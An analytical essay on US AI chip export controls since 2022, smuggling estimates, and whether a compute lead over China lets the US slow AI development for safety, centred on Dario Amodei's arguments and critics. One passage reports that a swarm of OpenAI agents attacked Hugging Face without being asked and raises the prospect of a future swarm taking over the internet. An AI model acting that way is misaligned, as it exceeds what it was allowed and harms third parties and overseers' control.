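# Chip export controls as an alternative to slowing down AI

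## What do the US chip controls forbid, and how have they changed since 2022?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the specialised chips that companies use to build artificial intelligence (AI). The restrictions are export controls, which forbid selling or transferring listed goods abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS justified the controls on military grounds, but some people who worry about AI safety have since come to favour them for another reason. They think the US cannot slow AI development alone, because China would overtake it, and they hope that holding China back would let the US develop AI more carefully. Whether the controls can do that depends a good deal on what they cover, which has changed every year.

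Developers need these chips because training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions, and running the model takes more each time someone uses it. Ordinary processors are too slow for this. AI chips, most of which Nvidia sells, perform thousands of these operations at once, and the leading developers link tens of thousands of chips or more into a single cluster. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

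The US can restrict compute because the chips depend on American companies and technology. Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD, design them in the US. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them with machines from the Dutch company ASML, other equipment from American and Japanese firms, and American design software. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US also claims authority over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip can need a US licence even if it never enters the US.

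Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known statement of the aim in September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. He said the US had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. BIS more specifically cited Chinese military uses of AI, including weapons, signals intelligence and mass surveillance. Neither Sullivan nor BIS presented the controls as a way to gain time for AI safety.

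### The 2022 and 2023 thresholds

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered a chip only if it met two conditions. First, its processing performance, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed, had to be at least 4,800. (Multiplying by bit length makes figures for different bit lengths comparable, since a chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.) Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Transfer speed matters because a large model has to be trained across many chips at once, and slow links leave them idle.

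Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16). Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions and needed a licence. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but fell outside the rule because its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The slower links made large clusters somewhat less efficient.

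BIS closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revision dropped the transfer-speed condition and kept the 4,800 threshold for what it now called total processing performance, or TPP. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without this measure, a manufacturer could have split one large chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and packaged them together. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A second band covered chips below those thresholds that had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship many of these to China if they notified BIS beforehand and it did not object.

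The A800, with a TPP of 4,992, was now covered. Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, 32 points below the lower band. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, also just under the relevant threshold of 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
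|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not covered | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

The H20 had faster memory and faster chip-to-chip links than the A100, and the 2023 thresholds did not cover either. Memory speed matters a lot when a company runs a finished model for its users, so a chip that was poor for training under these limits could still run models well.

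In the 2023 revision, BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, many in the Middle East and Central Asia, to stop chips reaching China through them. It began requiring licences for shipments to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

The 2022 rule also restricted the equipment that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted related controls in 2023. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added more equipment and, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. These controls affect how soon China could replace Nvidia's chips with its own.

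### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS went much further. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the diffusion rule, would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. BIS argued that the most capable models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also thought the technology could improve healthcare and education in the hands of "validated entities operating under secure conditions", so it wanted chips to spread to buyers and places it had vetted.

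The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The US and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy more or less freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, still faced a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant it. All other countries fell into the middle tier. In *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, Bean lists Singapore, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates among them.

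The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) limited each middle-tier country to chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the ceiling was roughly 50,000 chips, a figure also given in Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. A government that made security commitments to Washington could double its country's ceiling. Each buyer could also order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the ceiling.

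Companies that wanted to build large data centres could apply for their own approval, with conditions that included cybersecurity standards and guard patrols. A company with approval in a single country was allowed up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Cloud companies from top-tier countries could get a worldwide approval, but had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

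The diffusion rule was also the first US control on trained AI models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model without the chips that trained it. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the control applied to models with unpublished weights that were trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS exempted any model less capable than the best one with published weights, because guarding a model weaker than one anyone could download would achieve little.

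Nvidia objected immediately. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, argued that the rule would put bureaucrats in charge of how American companies design and sell technology that was already widely available, and that it would squander the American advantage it was supposed to protect. Partner countries objected to the tiers. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle tier, and the European Commission complained that the US was treating parts of a single market differently. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, disputed the defence that the caps would hurt few countries because most data centres were in the US and the top tier. It said that Malaysia had been on track to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026, and that India, Saudi Arabia and others had staked their AI plans on buying more chips.

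The Trump administration agreed with the objectors. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff to ignore the rule, so no company ever had to comply with the caps. BIS promised a replacement, and on the same day it issued guidance warning companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models. The guidance did not create a new licence requirement.

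### Selling to China again

By then, policy on direct sales to China had begun to change back and forth. In April 2025 the government, without changing the published thresholds, notified Nvidia that the H20 would now need a licence. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government reversed itself and said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Supporters of the reversal argued that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

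On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. The government collects its share through a 25% tariff that Trump imposed in January 2026 on chips of this class passing through the US to buyers abroad.

BIS wrote the decision into its regulations on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they were already on sale in the US. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both fall within those limits. The TPP threshold of 4,800 still determines which chips need a licence. BIS may still refuse one, but it now considers applications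 for chips with more than three times that TPP, which it would previously have been expected to reject.

An exporter has to meet several conditions to get this review:

- It must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
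- An independent laboratory in the US must check the chips before they leave.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The 50% limit is fairly loose. Once American customers have received 100,000 H200s, it allows 50,000 to go to China, about as many as the diffusion rule would have allowed Poland over three years without special approval. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. It might therefore grant a Chinese company a licence to put H200s in a data centre in Shanghai, but would probably refuse one for the same chips in Kuala Lumpur.

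### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, remote access to chips was mostly legal, so a Chinese company that could not buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia could still rent time on someone else's. BIS had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing time over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

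The rule that changed this appears under several dates. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule was published and took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

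Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of the leading developers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restriction as covering data centres in the embargoed countries, but the official summary in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes clear that it depends on where the customers have their headquarters.

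According to Morrison Foerster, an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites that function as one, and it cannot buy chips for a permitted customer and later rent them to a Chinese one. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run, which BIS does not regard as the same kind of security threat. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 give grounds for contesting them.

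The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (buyers might pass the chips on). Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Chip factories must already presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS now allows fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is from a country that faces a licence requirement.

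The November rule formally repealed the diffusion rule, eighteen months after BIS said it would. It partly serves as the promised replacement, but is much narrower than the diffusion rule. It has no worldwide licence requirement for ordinary sales and no national caps, and it drops the control on model weights.

In September 2025, BIS expanded its restrictions on blacklisted companies to cover firms at least half owned by them, but in November 2025 it suspended the expansion for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), issued the same month as the remote-access rule, prolonged that suspension to 10 January 2027. No newer chip rule seems to have followed by early December 2026. The public can comment on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027.

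## How could chip controls let the US stay ahead and still be careful?

The argument that chip controls could buy time for AI safety comes largely from the AI industry, and its most prominent advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. In Amodei's essays and interviews it amounts to five premises:

1. If the US slows AI development alone, China takes the lead.
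2. The capability of a country's AI models depends mainly on how much compute it has.
3. Export controls can keep China's compute far below America's.
4. The resulting lead is long enough for the US to give up part of it and still be first.
5. American companies will give up that part for safety work and not use it to race one another.

The lead is the time by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. The buffer is the part of that lead the US could give up.

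Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought a two-year lead over China, rather than a two-month one, could determine whether developers handled superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safely, because the leading country could give up some of its lead to take more care. He focused more on keeping the laboratories' secrets from Chinese spies, while Amodei focuses more on chips.

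Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument, since the controls limit the chips available to its Chinese competitors. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology companies, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was leading the AI race in September 2026, preparing to go public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. He thinks this disqualifies Amodei from setting the industry's pace. The commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Anthropic has kept making it when the government disagreed. But Anthropic has supplied most of the detailed versions of the argument, so each premise needs checking separately.

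### Why hold China back instead of slowing down?

In February 2025 Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, asked Amodei how he came to support export controls after long worrying about an AI race. Amodei replied that opponents of American AI laws often say China would jump ahead if the US slowed itself down, and that they are "absolutely correct". The US can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding China back. Amodei preferred holding China back because speeding up leaves less time to be careful. If the US were two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to make sure its own systems were safe. Amodei called this a guess and said it "may be futile".

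In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay on the risks of AI, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, that other companies would build it nearly as fast if one held back, and that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every democratic country stopped. He saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. He instead proposed "a slight moderation", which would deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years and use the resulting buffer to build AI more carefully.

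Some readers objected that Amodei was applying two standards. In the same essay, he rejects confident predictions that AI will turn on humanity, arguing that nobody can work out from theory how such new systems will behave. Predicting whether rival governments would agree to slow down also means forecasting something without precedent, and the answer could change if the evidence of danger became clearer or if a group of countries bargained seriously for a deal. Training a powerful model takes many chips in data centres that are hard to hide. Export controls depend on this, but it would also help inspectors check a mutual slowdown.

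I think this objection shows that "untenable" is too strong, but it does little to weaken the first premise, which is only about the US slowing down alone. Amodei had also been less categorical in the ChinaTalk interview, where he said that compelling evidence of danger might change the two governments' behaviour and that people who want a pause should make producing that evidence their top priority.

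Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the US cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. But *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities a country must lead on, by how much and for how long. Having models that are a few months ahead does not obviously lead to military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances. Bauschard sees little reason to assume that the US would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

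### Why chips?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a lower reported cost. Some people concluded that chips mattered less than they had thought, but Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025).

The reasoning starts from scaling laws, the observation that models improve fairly smoothly as developers put more compute into training them. In Amodei's made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, one that costs $10 million solves 40%, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. If someone finds a method that is twice as efficient, the 40% model costs $5 million. Companies spend the $5 million they save on training a better model, because better models are worth so much. The company with more chips can therefore still build the better model.

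Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, there would be two AI powers, and China might pull ahead militarily by directing more of its talent and industry to weapons. If China didn't have them, the US and its allies would lead alone, at least for a while. Amodei argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion.

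On this view, the controls only have to work for a limited time. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but that this was almost irrelevant because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, adds that an advantage in compute should also lead to an advantage in algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute, and AI models increasingly help to run them. Anthropic put the US lead at "at least several months" at the time, and thought the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightened the controls and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Outside the industry, CNAS (2025), a Washington policy institute, also expected the gap to widen as the controls took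 effect, provided current technical trends continued.

### How much time would the lead buy?

How much the US can afford to slow down depends heavily on the size of its lead. If it is 24 months ahead and gives up six months to be careful, it is still 18 months ahead. If it is only six months ahead, the same delay uses up the whole lead. Stopping completely for six months or working at half speed for a year would each shorten the lead by six months if China kept going at full speed. The US can't use those months again unless it later pulls further ahead.

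A simple model relates the US advantage in chips to its lead in years. A country's effective compute is its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If both countries have equally good algorithms, the US has R times as much compute as China, and effective compute grows g-fold a year in both, then China reaches today's American level after T years, where g^T = R. The US lead is therefore T = ln R / ln g.

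Anthropic cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. At the other end, Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, reports a projection that large sales of advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage to about twofold. The model gives these leads:

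| US compute advantage (R) | Lead if g = 4 | Lead if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 11-fold | 21 months | 12 months |
| 2-fold | 6 months | 4 months |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, but they show a problem for the argument. Faster progress shortens the lead, even if the ratio of chips stays the same. If AI begins to speed up AI research, the US will have fewer months to be careful just when the systems become most dangerous. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that better algorithms and hardware together made each dollar spent on training about four times as effective every year. Developers were also spending more, so the right value of g was probably higher than four.

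The assumption of equal algorithms could be wrong in either direction. If more compute leads to better algorithms, as Anthropic expects, the lead would be longer. If Chinese companies copy American methods or distil American models, it would be shorter. The 11-fold ratio also compares countries, but several American companies share the American total, so the best-equipped of them might have a much smaller advantage over its strongest Chinese rival.

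### Would companies spend the lead on safety?

The final premise seems to me the weakest. An American company that spends six months on safety falls six months behind its American rivals too, and chip controls don't slow those rivals down.

Amodei argues that the US could stay ahead and still be careful by legally requiring its AI companies to take precautions. No higher authority can bind the US and China, but Congress can bind OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, so each company would know that the others were taking the same precautions. A lead over China would make such laws easier to pass by weakening the objection that they would let China overtake the US. Anthropic similarly argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

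That gives Congress an opportunity it still has to take. In January 2026 Amodei admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected both stronger chip controls and modest regulation. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, which would require outside testing and let the government block dangerous models. The last premise is therefore partly a prediction about American politics.

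Advocates of the controls also want the lead for other purposes. Amodei's DeepSeek essay raises the possibility that the US could turn a temporary lead into a "durable advantage", and in April 2025 Anthropic wrote that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the May 2026 paper's hopeful scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028. A government that believes these claims will be reluctant to give up a quarter of its lead. The paper's three policy recommendations are to close loopholes in the controls, stop distillation and promote exports of American AI. None of them would require anyone to use the lead for safety.

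Alexander estimated the cost of safety rules by looking at those American legislators had proposed by 2025, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mostly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. Alexander put the cost of such tests at around $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a future model. People at AI companies suggested that delay and complexity would bring the total to about 1% of training costs, and Alexander allowed another 1% for the next round of rules. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold.

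In the model above, with g = 4, a cost of 1 to 2% means a delay of three to five days. This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary safety laws would make the US lose the race. But it also means that the US would need hardly any lead to adopt those laws. The lead matters only for precautions that would cause much longer delays, such as some that Amodei proposed in September 2026.

### From buffer to pacing

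On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which says that companies must improve their models more slowly. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean limiting how fast capabilities advance, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change of view. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

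Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers would have had little to do with the extra time, and he compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the failures that researchers need to study, so he now believes that "even an extra year or two" of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

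The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
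3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Chip controls determine how far the US can slow down before that last step succeeds. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei as saying that American slowing should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian countries, because Chinese projects that were not slowing down would otherwise pull ahead. Amodei therefore asked the US government to refuse China both advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). His requests also covered distillation and better security at AI companies.

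In January Amodei had offered chip controls as an alternative to a substantial slowdown, but by September he was treating them as a condition for one. His reasoning had changed less than his tone, since in both essays the US can slow down only as far as its lead allows. In May Anthropic put that lead at several months, which is too short for the US to take an extra year or two and stay ahead. The US would have to lengthen its lead a great deal first, or persuade China to slow down as well.

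At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation. One is a "speed limit" that would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and described the international step as coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) names the three bills Amodei supports for that purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

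### Too much slowing, or too little?

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win the AI race by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks pacing would damage both efforts. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months.

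Amodei's limit partly addresses the worry about superintelligence, because the US would still be first if it slowed by less than its lead. But the US would have to know how long its lead is, and Chinese companies may have models they have not released. Using up all of an uncertain lead would be reckless. The limit also does not help with open-weight models. If inspections and recalls made open-weight models impractical for American companies, China could gain users however few chips it had.

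In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the opposite complaint. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version that Anthropic is trying out would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it stayed in force throughout. Lifland welcomes both waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

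The table compares these delays with a long and a short lead, on the assumption that China does not slow down at all.

| Measure | Time used | Left of a 24-month lead | Left of a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules proposed by 2025 | 3–5 days | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| 14-day waiting period | 2–4 weeks | About 23 months | About 5 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 2–5 months | 19–22 months | 1–4 months |
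| Amodei's 2025 example | 6 months | 18 months | None |
| "An extra year or two" | 12–24 months | 0–12 months | China ahead |
| Lifland's "many years" | Several years | China ahead | China ahead |

The US might lose somewhat less by slowing down, because Chinese companies that learn from American models would slow down too. Even so, chip controls alone are not enough on Lifland's view. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek a deal with China, and try to slow China down only if the talks failed. Simon Goldstein and Salib also want a deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and they would use the threat of trade restrictions to get a mutual one.

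Even the modest version of pacing needs cooperation that does not yet exist. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) says that companies must first agree on what to limit, such as capabilities or research compute, and then on how to check one another. The government would have to remove legal obstacles, possibly including antitrust law, and bind any company that refused to join. In September President Trump was not interested. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI responded favourably to the first essay, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's regulatory proposals.

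Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that voluntary steps can fill the gap. Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors are backed by government penalties. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

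## Have the controls kept China short of computing power, and its models behind?

China has far less computing power than the United States, but its best models are only some months behind the best American ones. The controls affect models only by limiting computing power, and Chinese companies have other ways to improve their models, including learning from American models. The gap in computing power and the gap between models therefore need separate evidence.

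### How much compute does China have?

Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips in China, but *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, contains enough figures to work out a rough total. Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two. By the end of 2025 China had made or legally imported the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, and smugglers had added perhaps 660,000. Together that is just under 1.9 million, about 9% of a world total of around 22 million. Even if American companies owned only half of the world total, they had more than five times as much computing power as China.

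The smuggling figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

Epoch's researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. They first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations of 2024 and 2025 allege were diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About nine-tenths of these come from two cases, the Super Micro prosecution described below and Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported, and the researchers allow for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. They then guessed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that the authorities and journalists detect about a quarter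 of smuggling. Their estimate by this method was 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and gave 700,000.

The second method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). They estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, providing roughly 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, though the share could have been anywhere from 1% to 40%. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call this data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at ChinaTalk later extended their estimate to the end of 2025. The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share assumptions about the sellers and draw on some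 of the same press reports.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher figure, based largely on private data about the chip supply chain. It estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s, if each uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. Newer chips would do more computing with the same electricity.

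Their public evidence is trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. But legal shipments of ordinary servers through Malaysia would also produce a gap, because China lists the country where a server was made and Taiwan lists the country it ships to. The prices are better evidence. Goods arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which suggests they were AI servers, and the average rose sharply in 2026.

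| Estimate | Period | Smuggled into China | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts (about 1 million H100s or more) | None given |

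The simple model of the US lead, T = ln R / ln g, gives a rough estimate of how much smuggling has shortened it. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100s to China's other 1.2 million multiplies its compute by about 1.55, which shortens the lead by ln 1.55 / ln g years. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, that is just under four months, or two to seven months across Epoch's range for the number of smuggled chips. Lifland's estimates of the delay from Amodei's proposed waiting period run from about two to five months, so smuggling may have shortened the lead by a similar amount.

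### What have prosecutors proved?

Prosecutors have proved much less than these estimates imply. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers to China. Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, is not a defendant. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that one of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the second defendant, the company's co-founder, denies the charges. The third, a former sales manager, was a fugitive at the time of the indictment.

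The $2.5 billion also does not measure how much reached China. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors say that most of the servers ended up there, but the indictment gives an explicit figure only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth allegedly arrived.

An FBI investigation of another Californian company, Earthmade Computer, led to its owner's arrest on 1 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that the owner used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. These are still only charges, whereas the Hao Global case, which involved 1,776 H100s, produced a plea deal.

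In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over chip technology smuggled to China, according to Fortune (2026). Applied Materials accounted for $252 million of that, for illegally shipping chipmaking equipment, so the total is weak evidence about AI chip smuggling.

Smuggling also continues outside the big cases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three likely routes, including direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes.

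### Which chips could China use legally?

Chinese companies bought many chips before the US restricted them, and others that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits, such as the H20. They imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, a third of its central estimate for smuggled chips. This comparison understates how useful H20s are for running models, because they have fast memory.

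The US then allowed H20 sales again, but China restricted the imports. Something similar happened with the more powerful H200. The newsletter AI Central reports that, as of April 2026, Nvidia had earned nothing from selling the H200 in China, and that Beijing chose to direct demand to Chinese suppliers. China's government has therefore caused some of the country's shortage.

Chinese companies could also get American chips outside China. Anthropic cites Financial Times reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Smuggling estimates leave out this compute, so they understate what Chinese developers can use. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that selling advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad requires a licence, but it let the subsidiaries keep running chips they already had. FDD's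 *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) infers that American firms may have made such sales for over a year.

The November 2026 rule on remote access had visible effects within about two weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. These reports are about new capacity and financing. Existing data centres have until February to obtain a licence, so it is too early to tell how much compute Chinese companies will lose.

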